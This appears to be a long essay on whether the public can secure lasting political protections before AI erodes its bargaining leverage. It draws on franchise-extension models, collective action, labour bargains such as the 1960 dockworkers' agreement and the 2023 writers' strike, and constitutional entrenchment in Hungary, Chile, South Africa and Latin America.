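In all these franchise models, the threat recurs with the same probability forever. AI might instead make it rarer each year until it disappears, so applying the models here requires some care.

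Acemoglu and Robinson's account of broken promises becomes stronger when people are unlikely to be able to threaten revolt again. As q, the chance of such a crisis in any period, approaches zero, the poor expect no further payments and prefer to revolt now. In their model, the elite sometimes keeps paying in quiet periods to avoid punishment at the next crisis, which lets it avoid extending the vote in more cases. But when q is zero there is no next crisis, and the elite stops paying at the first opportunity. Any other arrangement that relies on people punishing rulers later fails for the same reason.

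In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model, the vote solves the problem of promises not outlasting the pressure that produced them, because the model assumes nobody can take the vote away. They justify this assumption by arguing that people who have already formed parties are hard to exclude, but that difficulty is itself a form of leverage. If AI made excluding them much easier, the assumption would need some other support. Acemoglu acknowledges this gap in his 2026 notes, where he asks why elites do not reverse democracy and says that citizens' de jure power may or may not be sufficient.

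Rulers may also keep a promise because it benefits them. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) models an elite that is tempted to seize whatever other people build, so those people invest little. Extending property rights to more groups can solve this without the elite giving up control, because it makes spending on public goods more attractive to the elite. Such a promise needs no threat to sustain it. However, the elite in the model benefits because other people's investment makes the country richer, and it would lose that benefit if AI systems produced nearly everything.

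Rulers might also keep their promises because they could easily afford to. If AI multiplied output many times, a government could give everyone a comfortable income from a small share of it, and the elite would gain little from repeal. This is a serious reason to expect lower repeal rates than the models imply, but it applies better to a fixed income than to political power. A majority with the vote could always demand a larger share or restrict what the owners of AI could do with it, so the elite would still have a motive to take the vote away.

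Scholars also disagree over whether bargains of this kind explain democracy at all. Acemoglu describes the statistical evidence linking unrest to wider voting rights as consistent with the theory but says that much remains to be done. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, argues that democratisation has often followed from rulers' errors. If so, a ruler who misjudged how quickly AI would make concessions unnecessary might grant protections during the transition that no careful ruler would. The next ruler could still try to take them back.

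## Why publics may fail to act in time

The millions of people in a real population have to persuade one another to act, often without knowing how long their leverage will last, so they could miss their chance to bargain even if nearly all of them would gain from it. The franchise model leaves out this problem by treating the poor as a single player that knows its strength and when to use it.

### Free riders and the missing deadline

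If a strike wins a constitutional right, everyone gets it, including those who kept working. Each person therefore does best by letting others strike. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Mancur Olson described it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose ten million workers could each give up $2,000 in pay to win a protection worth $20,000 to each of them. If the strike succeeded, each would come out $18,000 ahead. But if one more striker raises the chance of success by one in ten million, a worker who joins loses $2,000 and gains, on average, a fifth of a cent.

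Olson argued that small groups can often overcome free riding because each member has a large stake, while large groups need to reward individuals who contribute or penalize those who don't. A union might reserve insurance or access to jobs for its members. But people also strike and march out of anger or duty, which personal gain can't explain. Voting also takes far less effort and risk than striking, so free riding should be less of an obstacle to protections that people can win at an election.

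People also don't know how long they have to act. Nobody can say when AI will make strikes harmless, whereas a union knows when its contract expires and can prepare a strike for that day. If the chance of losing leverage for good were 10% a year, each extra year of waiting would look fairly safe, but people who waited five years would have a 41% chance of being too late.

If bottlenecks temporarily raise workers' leverage, people could use that time to strengthen institutions, as Rose Hadshar suggested to 80,000 Hours. But the added leverage could equally make people complacent, since workers whose wages are rising have little reason to think their bargaining power is about to disappear.

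### Why AI ranks low among voters' concerns

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andy Hall argues that Americans are anxious about AI but that a political backlash has not begun. He defines a backlash as demands for specific, punitive policies, not just a poor opinion of AI. In May, he reported that AI was not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important, although in January it had been rising faster than any other. In a Fox News poll that let people answer in their own words, no more than 1% named it the country's most important issue.

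Hall also collected the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Most dealt with immediate problems such as child safety. The bills about work were modest. Democrats mainly wanted limits on monitoring employees and on automated hiring and firing, while Republicans preferred collecting data and planning for the workforce. None prepared for job losses on the scale that AI executives predict. Candidates were cautious too. Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate known for his AI policies, proposed less than OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves suggested. Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed the building of data centres, but Hall thinks opposition to data centres may have more to do with local objections to construction than with AI. The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 will be the first national test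 of whether voters' and candidates' positions have changed since Hall wrote.

Hall's explanation is that few voters have lost their jobs to AI so far, and that US politics reacts to harm instead of anticipating it. He guesses that a real backlash will start when unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. Donald Trump would have lost in 2024 if his vote share had been two points lower. Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary", and the estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose because the economy was doing badly. AI might raise unemployment during a boom, and voters might react differently.

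If the guess is right, people might still be able to wait for harm before reacting. After a two-point rise, more than nine in ten people in the labour force would still have jobs, and so most of their leverage over production. But leverage could fall without unemployment rising much. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. In the same scenario, their forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%. Official figures don't count people as unemployed once they stop looking for work, so millions could leave the workforce without triggering the backlash. Replacing soldiers and police with machines would barely affect the unemployment rate.

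### Asking for money, and asking too late

People who do act may use their leverage to win something other than lasting protections. Hadshar imagines elections in which nobody has a job and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. They don't press for checks and balances because they don't see how much these will matter once everyone lives on handouts. People might make such choices because a pay rise would help them next month, whereas a legal limit on military AI would help only if a later government tried to abuse the technology. A union leader who secured the limit but no pay rise might soon be voted out.

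Some demands about jobs would serve people's longer-term interests. Hall expects that after large job losses, people will demand measures including bans on AI in particular sectors and a rule that employers must get workers' consent before automating their work. The bans would give people more time to bargain, and the consent rule would go further by giving workers a veto they could use more than once.

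Losing a job gives people a reason to act but takes away much of their ability to. They can no longer strike, they may have lost touch with their union, and they are living on savings. They can still vote and protest, and others may act on their behalf. Hall draws on research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. An electrician whose daughter can't find a first office job might therefore vote or strike for protections.

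Hadshar gives confusion and the speed of events as the two main reasons why the public might fail to stop a concentration of power that almost nobody wants. Confusion could delay even people who have the motive and the means to act. Powerful groups could hide what they were doing, and they might have much better AI for analysing events than everyone else. People might also come to rely on AI systems for news, and the companies or governments running those systems could bias the output. Hadshar accepts that AI could instead make fact-checking cheaper and improve public understanding.

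It is already hard to tell which job losses AI has caused. Hall points out that recent US graduates stopped having lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Their unemployment is now slightly higher, which looks like an effect of AI unless you know when the change happened. Until people can agree on figures, governments and employers will be able to blame job losses on something other than AI.

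### Whether to wait for a backlash

In the franchise model, rulers offer less as the threat against them fades, which suggests that the public should bargain early. AI companies have already made early offers, including public wealth funds, but Hall thinks these will fail. He compares them to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. The companies wrote the terms and want to keep their position, so the public may see the offer as illegitimate, or accept it and ask for more. The public also has no organised group to enforce it. Hall argues that America's major social contracts came out of conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes and popular movements such as Huey Long's.

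This is a good objection to settlements that companies write, but it is much weaker against protections that unions, parties or voters demand for themselves. The New Deal example even supports demanding protections early. Sit-down strikers in the 1930s could stop a car factory because it couldn't run without them. If people wait for a crisis that comes when AI runs the factories, they may be just as angry but unable to stop production by striking.

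Hall wants AI companies and the government to measure job losses better, and scholars to work out policies before a crisis, because he expects politicians in a crisis to grab whatever ideas are at hand. He also suggests commitments that would automatically require companies to share their profits once unemployment reached an agreed level, so nobody would have to predict when that would happen. However, the commitment problem would remain, because the payments would fall due just when people were losing the ability to insist on them.

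### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast bargained over machines before the machines had taken most of their work. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that kept many men employed. Crews often had eight men for each hatch, with four resting while the other four worked. Cargo arriving on a pallet had to go onto the pier and then onto another pallet before loading. In 1960 the union and the employers' association, the Pacific Maritime Association, agreed to the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*. It let employers drop or relax many of these rules and bring in labour-saving machinery, provided they did not speed up the work of individual men.

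In return, employers financed a fund of $29 million, nearly all of it over five and a half years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income if machinery reduced the men's hours, and paid for early retirement, retirement bonuses, and death and disability benefits. The employers also agreed not to lay off fully registered men because of higher productivity. The union gave up some leverage as well as its work rules. The men had to keep working during disputes unless their health or safety was at risk, and a stoppage that broke the agreement could reduce the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day.

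The benefits went only to men who were already fully registered. In *B Men and Automation*, Stan Weir (1967) attacked the union's leaders for this. He described a second class of regular dockworkers, the "B men", who paid dues and did much of the heaviest work but had no vote. They helped earn the money in the fund but could not share in it, and neither could casual workers or men who became full members after 1960. Weir was a hostile critic, but the text of the agreement does limit coverage to "present fully registered" men.

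The machines also arrived later than the agreement allowed for. War shipments and growing trade kept the men busy, so the fund had money left over in 1966, and 8,726 of them received about $1,223 each, more than a third of the fund in total. The union then negotiated a second fund of $34.5 million and a retirement payment of $13,000, but gave up the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. Productivity rose most sharply in the next few years, as containers spread, so the union had given up the guarantee just before its members needed it.

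When the second agreement expired in 1971, about 15,000 dockworkers closed the Pacific ports for 134 days, then the longest dock strike in US history. In *Mechanizing the Waterfront*, Travis Johnston links the strike to younger men who had received no share of the earlier settlement. He argues that the union had little leverage by then and that the strike gave it little control over mechanisation. But the strikers won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for full members and 18 for B men. They also won a tax on containers that other workers had packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled it illegal within months (*Wage Chronology* supplement, 1974). The workforce fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, though limits on hiring meant regular workers bore less of the loss.

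FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* presents the 1960 agreement as giving up job control in return for cash for retiring men. That is fair for later workers, but the union kept its place in the ports. The Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East* explains that container shipping needs very expensive equipment, so its operators were willing to pay generously to avoid stoppages. Fewer dockworkers could do more damage by stopping work. Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win* describes a later contract that eliminated 400 to 600 clerks' jobs but guaranteed the clerks work until they retired and reserved the jobs using the new technology for union members. The union was still bargaining over automation in 2023.

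### The writers' strike of 2023

Film and television writers acted even earlier in a technology's development. The Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few of its members could have lost work to AI. Pay was a larger issue, but the Guild had also asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

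Under the contract that followed, studios could still use AI, but they couldn't count its output as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's pay or credit. They couldn't require writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from it. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and it couldn't stop studios from commissioning fewer scripts. It ran only until 1 May 2026, so the writers had less than three years of protection before they had to bargain again.

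### What made early action possible

Both groups had a union before the technology arrived, and both bargained with an association that could make promises on behalf of most of the industry. Both unions could also point to the date their contract expired. The dockworkers could limit the benefits to registered men, which reduced free riding but left out the people who would do the work later.

The dockworkers also had time to learn. They had discussed machinery with their employers since the early 1950s, and in 1959 they accepted $1.5 million to allow some machinery while the two sides studied the problem for another year. The employers could not reduce the size of work crews during that year, so the union still had something valuable to bargain with in 1960.

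Employees of AI companies are in a similar position today, because their employers can't easily replace them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. They used that leverage to decide who ran the company, but employees could make a similar threat to demand outside oversight.

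The general public has no contract that expires and no single organisation to bargain for it. Elections can provide a deadline, and existing parties and unions can do some of the organising. People would also need something that AI companies can't get without their consent, just as employers couldn't change the work rules without the dockworkers' consent. Permission to build data centres may be the nearest equivalent, and some voters are already trying to withhold it.

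## Constitutional clauses that are hard or forbidden to amend

People who want a promise to bind future governments usually ask for it to be written into the constitution, which is normally harder to change than ordinary law. Lawyers call this extra difficulty entrenchment. In the franchise model, entrenchment should lower the chance of repeal. During the transition to AI, people might entrench regular elections, a share of AI companies' profits, or a rule that only human officers may command the police. Any such clause is a parchment safeguard, a text that works only if others choose to honour it.

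### How constitutions resist amendment

*The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a book chapter comparing amendment rules, says the usual obstacles to amendment are qualified majorities, approval by several bodies, referendums and delays, and that drafters can combine them. In the United States, Congress normally proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote in both houses, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it, so any thirteen states can block it.

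A supermajority requirement forces a government to win over its opponents, unless it already has enough seats or can remove the people who would vote against it. In 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act got the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, but the government had already arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding.

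Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can throw out a parliament that has approved an amendment they dislike. Suppose opponents of a clause win enough seats to repeal it at one election in five. If elections were independent, they would win two in a row one time in 25. But a party that wins once can rewrite the electoral rules to help itself win again, so the protection is weaker than this suggests.

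Constitutions can also protect some clauses more than others. In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau recommend making most provisions fairly easy to change and reserving the hardest procedure for a few. In South Africa, for example, most amendments need the votes of two-thirds of the National Assembly, but changing the founding values in the constitution's first section needs three-quarters.

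An eternity clause forbids any amendment to certain parts of a constitution. Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, for example, rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in federal lawmaking, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Such clauses have become common. Yaniv Roznai reports in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* that 17% of constitutions from 1789 to 1944 had unamendable provisions, as did 27% from 1945 to 1988 and 53% from 1989 to 2013.

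Courts sometimes protect parts of a constitution that has no eternity clause. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), India's Supreme Court ruled seven to six that Parliament could amend any article but could not damage the constitution's "basic structure", a limit the judges inferred from the document as a whole. Within days, the government passed over three judges from the majority and made a dissenter chief justice. In 1976, during a state of emergency, Parliament passed an amendment barring courts from reviewing constitutional amendments, which the Court struck down in 1980.

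The doctrine survived, but it gave Indians little protection during the emergency. In 1975 the Court used it against an amendment that shielded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election from legal challenge, but still upheld her election. The following year it accepted that people the government had detained could not ask a court to release them. Gandhi left office because she called an election in 1977 and lost.

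### How governments get around the rules

Roznai (2014) points out that most eternity clauses do not protect themselves, so a government can first repeal the ban on amendment and then amend whatever it protected. Hungary's old constitution had a similar gap. It required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but only two-thirds to pass an amendment. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to delete the four-fifths rule. Drafters can close this gap by applying the protection to the clause that creates it.

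A government can also replace the whole constitution. *Constraining Constitutional Change* (Landau and Dixon, 2015) describes amendment and replacement as two of the main tools of would-be autocrats, and warns that either is often difficult to reverse. Landau had earlier coined "abusive constitutionalism" for using legal constitutional change to make a state markedly less democratic. In Venezuela in 1999, Hugo Chávez held a referendum on calling an assembly to write a new constitution, although the existing one did not provide for this. The Supreme Court let him proceed. His supporters won more than 90% of the seats, and the assembly then took over powers from the elected congress. Even the German Basic Law allows for its own replacement, in Article 146, if the German people freely adopt another constitution.

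Lastly, a ruler with enough force can ignore the constitution. Ukraine's constitution forbids any amendment that would violate the country's territorial integrity, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 anyway. *The Eternal Territory?* (2019) uses the case to examine whether constitutional theory has any answer to such a crisis. The clause could bind Ukraine's parliament but not the Russian army. A domestic ruler whose army consisted largely of AI systems might be almost as free to ignore such a clause.

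### Presidential term limits in three Latin American countries

Rulers who want to stay in office have often turned to the courts. Landau and Dixon (2020) found in *Abusive Judicial Review* that judges in several countries have helped dismantle democracy, for example by eliminating term limits or banning opposition parties. Experience in Colombia, Honduras and El Salvador suggests that the choice of judges can matter more than a clause's wording.

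Colombia has no eternity clause. In 2005 its Constitutional Court approved an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term, and his supporters later organised a referendum on a third. In February 2010 the court blocked the referendum by seven to two. It found serious irregularities in how the supporters had financed and passed the proposal. It also held that a third term would replace the constitution instead of amending it, partly because a president who served twelve years would influence the choice of too many of the officials meant to check him. Uribe was very popular, but he accepted the ruling, and his former defence minister won that year's election.

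Honduras had one of the world's strictest bans on presidential re-election. Its 1982 constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again, made this rule unamendable, and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In 2009 the army deposed President Manuel Zelaya after he tried to poll the public on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents saw as a way to lift the ban. In 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set the ban aside without any amendment, ruling that it violated the rights to free expression and political participation. Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in 2012. Hernández was president by the time of the ruling, and he won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

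El Salvador's constitution also forbade amending its requirement that the presidency change hands. On 1 May 2021, the first day of a new legislature in which President Nayib Bukele's party had a two-thirds majority, legislators dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber. In September the replacement judges ruled that Bukele could seek a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024. Constitutional amendments still needed approval from one legislature and ratification by the next, after an election. In January 2025 legislators removed that delay by allowing three-quarters of a single legislature to do both. On 31 July they voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election and lengthen the presidential term from five years to six.

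The constitutions of Honduras and El Salvador had stronger wording than Colombia's, but Colombia's president did not control the judges and obeyed their rulings. An eternity clause for the transition to AI would therefore need a way of choosing judges that no single party could dominate, because a government can replace five judges quickly and without advanced technology.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by Mila Versteeg and colleagues, found that about a third of the presidents who had reached the end of their final term since 2000 tried to stay in office, none by ignoring the constitution outright. More than a third of those attempts failed, usually because of widespread public resistance. Courts seldom stopped them, with Colombia as the notable exception.

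It is encouraging that presidents looked for legal cover, since it suggests that breaking the rules openly would have been risky. They may have feared that officials would refuse their orders or that people would protest. But much of that risk comes from presidents' dependence on other people's cooperation, so AI could reduce it. A president who no longer needed officials or soldiers would have less reason to get a sympathetic judge's approval first.

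### Hungary before and after the 2026 election

Fidesz won 53% of the vote in 2010 and received 68% of the seats, enough to write a new constitution without the opposition. It called this the Fundamental Law and amended it fifteen times in the next fourteen years, as Beáta Bakó recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026). The Constitutional Court resisted at first, and in 2012 it struck down parts of a set of "transitional provisions" that Fidesz had declared to be part of the constitution. Fidesz responded in 2013 by writing many of them into the constitution and limiting the court's review of amendments to whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, and the court accepted this limit.

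Fidesz also protected its policies against a future government. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the constitution reserved about 35 areas, including taxation and family policy, for "cardinal laws", which only two-thirds of parliament could change. Fidesz gave its appointees long terms in the courts and oversight bodies. A Budget Council could veto the budget, and if parliament had not passed one by the end of March, the president could dissolve parliament. A new government with a simple majority could therefore have lost office because Fidesz appointees refused to approve its budget.

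On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz. Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, almost exactly what Fidesz had won with the same vote share in 2022 (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). Fidesz had designed the electoral system to favour the largest party, which in 2026 was Tisza.

Topky.sk's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* reports that Tisza had 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. The entrenched rules hardly slowed the party. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which excludes Orbán. On 13 July it passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok,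 a Fidesz ally, abolished the Budget Council's veto, and moved taxation, public finances and several other areas out of the cardinal laws. It also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president.

Sulyok signed the amendment and left office on 20 July. The Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026) reports that parliament replaced him with András Baka, whom Fidesz had removed as head of the Supreme Court in 2011. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) reports that the prosecutor general resigned after Magyar repeatedly called on him to do so, although no such amendment targeted him.

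Fidesz's supporters challenged the amendments before the Constitutional Court and lost in August. Tímea Drinóczi explains in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) that the majority applied the limit on the court's powers that Fidesz had introduced in 2013. Several judges objected to parts of the amendments but agreed that they could not review the amendments' content. Some dissenters wanted to revive the reasoning that the court had used against Fidesz in 2012.

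If Tisza had won nine fewer seats, it would still have had 66% of parliament, but Fidesz could have kept its cardinal laws and most of its appointees in place. This kind of entrenchment gives strong protection until opponents reach the two-thirds threshold, after which it gives almost none. It also works equally well for rulers who want to limit what voters can do. If AI companies or an incumbent party wrote the constitutional settlement, they could entrench their own control just as Fidesz did.

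Hungarian scholars and rights groups disagree about whether Tisza should have used these powers. Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) notes that the party had promised in its manifesto to end Sulyok's term and that the government presents the measures as transitional. Gizińska reports that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, supported reversing Fidesz's changes but warned that ending one named official's term by amendment would let later majorities do the same. Critics also objected to a new twelve-year limit on members of parliament, which will prevent 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again.

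Tisza has promised a new constitution. Its legal spokesman also wants a more proportional electoral system within about two years, which would make future two-thirds majorities rarer. Bakó supports this reform because it would force parties into coalitions, and she wants voters to approve changes to electoral law by referendum. The Center for American Progress points out that parliament still chooses constitutional judges under the existing rules, so the party with two-thirds of the seats can choose them without the opposition's support.

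The government has published a bill creating a forty-member body to help prepare the new constitution, according to 444's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026). The governing party would nominate ten members and the parliamentary opposition six, while civil society groups, lawyers, academics and others would choose the rest. Magyar also wants a referendum. *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* (2026), in the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet, points out that this needs valid votes from half of the 8.1 million people entitled to vote. Tisza received 3.3 million votes in April, so its opponents could defeat the constitution by staying at home. The turnout requirement would force Tisza to seek wider support, but it would also let a large minority block the removal of rules that Fidesz wrote.

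### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that half of national constitutions written since 1789 last no more than about 19 years. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, it would be 3.6% a year. With one-year periods, an institution in the franchise example would then be worth about 76, compared with 60 for a revolt, so people could reasonably accept it.

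This calculation is only a rough guide to the risk. A new constitution often keeps the voting rights of the old one, so replacement is less dangerous than repeal. But a government can also amend or ignore a clause while the constitution survives, as Honduras did. The estimate also comes from two centuries in which every government needed its people. If the slower forecasts discussed earlier are right, office workers would keep much of their leverage for more than twenty years, and by then an average constitution would probably be gone.

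Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions last longer if many groups take part in writing them, if they contain a lot of detail, and if they are fairly easy to amend. A government that can't amend a constitution has more reason to replace it. Wars, coups and other political crises also shorten constitutions' lives, and statistical analysis can't fully separate the effects of good design from those of the stable conditions that make it possible.

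The strictness of written amendment rules doesn't predict the number of amendments well either. In a study of 191 national constitutions, Marshfield found more amendments in countries that gave regions a strong role in approving them, though he had expected fewer. Parties that cooperate easily may pass amendments despite strict rules, and loose rules may not be enough when parties distrust each other.

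The effect of eternity clauses is particularly hard to test. Germany's Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3), perhaps because the clause deters bad proposals or perhaps because few German politicians have wanted to make them. Countries also tend to choose eternity clauses for a reason, such as a recent dictatorship, that itself affects democracy, so a simple comparison of countries with and without them would mix up the two effects. Roznai's figures show that drafters increasingly believe in such clauses, but they don't measure whether the clauses work.

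### Binding later generations to mistakes

Entrenchment may preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Richard Albert argues that the US Constitution has become almost impossible to update, and counts thousands of failed proposals in the last half-century. Dixon writes in *Constitutional amendment rules* that most commentators see amendment as a way to correct earlier choices in light of experience. People writing rules for AI would have very little experience to go on. For example, a clause that capped the size of AI training runs might become useless if a new method needed far less computing power, or it might block medical research that almost everyone wanted.

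Easy amendment can also make constitutional bargains harder to reach. Rosalind Dixon notes on the legal blog Balkinization (2022) that politicians may be less willing to negotiate constitutional compromises if they expect others to undo them, which is another instance of the commitment problem. She proposes a tiered design that also takes account of time, so that a constitution can be rigid where rigidity matters most and flexible elsewhere.

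For AI, the top tier might contain the rules that let people correct mistakes, such as regular elections, equal votes and courts that the government can't pack. Because these rules protect the vote, later majorities could still change AI policy. Tax rates, safety standards and limits on computing power could go in ordinary law. Hungary's cardinal laws instead entrenched policies such as pensions and taxation. The objection is therefore much stronger against entrenching detailed AI policy than against entrenching the vote.

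A guaranteed share of AI profits is a more difficult case, in the middle of the range. It would be a policy, and later voters might have good reasons to spend the money differently. But if voters could change it easily, so could a government that no longer needed them. One compromise would be to fix the public's share in the constitution and let parliament decide how to spend it. Another would be to make the share easier to raise than to lower. Judges would then have to decide whether a complicated change to company ownership or tax law had lowered it, so their independence would matter as much as the size of the share.

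## Rulers who wrote protections for themselves before leaving power

People bargaining during the transition to AI would try to entrench protections because they expected to have less power later. The closest historical parallel is dictators and ruling minorities, who have often been in the same position. Some of the protections they obtained lasted for decades.

### Courts as insurance

Politicians who expect to lose an election have a selfish reason to want strong courts. Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, compares judicial review, the power of judges to strike down laws, to an insurance policy. A governing party accepts that the court will block some of its plans in return for the court's restraint of the new government once the party is in opposition.

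Suppose having a court leaves a party 4 units worse off in each term it governs and 6 units better off in each term it spends in opposition. The court is worth having if the party expects to govern less than 60% of the time. A party certain of staying in power would not want one. Ginsburg therefore expects stronger courts where politicians are less sure who will win. He compared the design of constitutional courts in Eastern Europe with the strength of the largest party in the legislature and found support for this. His *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) explains the courts of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia in the same way.

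In *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000), Ran Hirschl argues from the cases of Israel, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa that elites often give power to judges because they are losing control of elected bodies. *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* adds that these elites form coalitions with influential business interests and with senior judges, who have their own reasons to want stronger courts. South Africa's National Party fits this description. It governed for nearly four decades without a bill of rights and became interested in one only as majority rule approached.

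In both theories, rulers accept limits because they may soon need the protection themselves. Rulers who expected AI to keep them in power permanently would not have that reason. But a governing party might want strong courts if it feared that a rival would soon control the AI systems, and ordinary people could benefit from those courts too. The best time to ask for such courts would be while nobody knew who would end up in control.

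### Chile after Pinochet

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a 1973 coup. In 1980 his government won approval for a new constitution in a vote held without an electoral register. The constitution provided for a 1988 plebiscite on whether he should stay for another eight years, and he lost it by 44% to 56%.

Pinochet remained president until March 1990, so his opponents needed his agreement to change anything before then. The two sides negotiated 54 amendments, which voters approved in July 1989. The amendments raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38, removed a ban on Marxist parties and made the constitution somewhat easier to amend. The opposition accepted most of the rest of the constitution in order to take office.

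Several of the remaining provisions protected the old regime. Nine senators were appointees, including four former commanders of the armed forces and police. In the 1989 election the opposition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but the appointees gave the right a majority of 25 to 22. Each electoral district had two seats, and a list needed twice as many votes as its nearest rival to win both. The right could therefore get half the seats with just over a third of the vote. Laws on subjects such as elections and the armed forces needed the support of four-sevenths of each house. The armed forces also received 10% of the value of the state copper company's exports, under a 1958 law that Pinochet's government had made more generous.

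| Protection | When it ended | Years after 1990 | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed senators | Abolished in 2005, left in March 2006 | 16 | Agreement between left and right |
| Two-seat districts | Law passed in 2015, first used in 2017 | 25 | A centre-left majority, with some votes from independents and the right |
| Copper revenue | Law passed in 2019 | 29 | Cross-party reform after a corruption scandal in the army |
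| Four-sevenths rule for key laws | January 2023 | Nearly 33 | Constitutional reform after the mass protests of 2019 |

Chile's right agreed to abolish the appointed senators partly because these seats no longer helped it. Elected presidents chose two of the nine, and former presidents could become senators for life, so the centre-left was gaining unelected seats too. The same reform let presidents dismiss military commanders. When the armed forces lost their copper revenue, they were given a multi-year equipment fund to replace it. Voters rejected two new constitutions, in 2022 and 2023, so the country still uses a heavily amended version of Pinochet's.

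Besides the constitution, Pinochet had command of the army to protect him. He kept it until March 1998, and no president could remove him. In May 1993, while the authorities were investigating army payments to his son, soldiers in combat dress gathered across the road from the presidential palace. The government later had the case dropped. Yet most of the constitutional protections lasted for many years after he gave up command, which suggests that they didn't depend only on fear of him. The right also kept winning a large share of the vote.

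### South Africa's settlement of 1993 to 1996

The National Party and the African National Congress (ANC) negotiated South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 while each could still do the other great harm. The ANC could call mass strikes, and the government controlled the army and police. Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the ANC, argued in 1992 that the ANC and its allies were not dealing with a defeated enemy. He proposed sharing power for a fixed period and giving guarantees to existing civil servants.

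South Africa's interim constitution entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to ministers in the cabinet until 1999, and any party with at least 80 to name a deputy president. The National Party won 82 seats in 1994, and its leader, F.W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. But the ANC had a large majority, and although it had to seek consensus in cabinet, it could make decisions without it. The National Party left the government in June 1996 because the final constitution did not extend power-sharing beyond 1999.

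The civil-service guarantee protected the jobs and pensions of existing officials, many of them white, during the transition. The new government needed these officials at first because few others had experience running ministries. From 1996 it offered them money to leave, and many accepted. This allowed it to replace much of the old civil service without breaking the guarantee.

The property clause has lasted much longer. It lets the government expropriate land in the public interest, including for land reform, but requires "just and equitable" compensation. In a case about land taken for a road, the Supreme Court of Appeal (2026) confirmed that courts should start with market value and then ask whether the resulting sum is just and equitable. Changing the clause requires the support of six of the nine provinces as well as the usual two-thirds of the National Assembly. In December 2021 an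 amendment to allow expropriation without compensation got 204 votes, 63 too few. Briefly News' *Expropriation Act is constitutionally sound* notes that both the Democratic Alliance and the Economic Freedom Fighters voted against it. The Democratic Alliance wanted to keep the protection, while the Economic Freedom Fighters wanted a more radical change.

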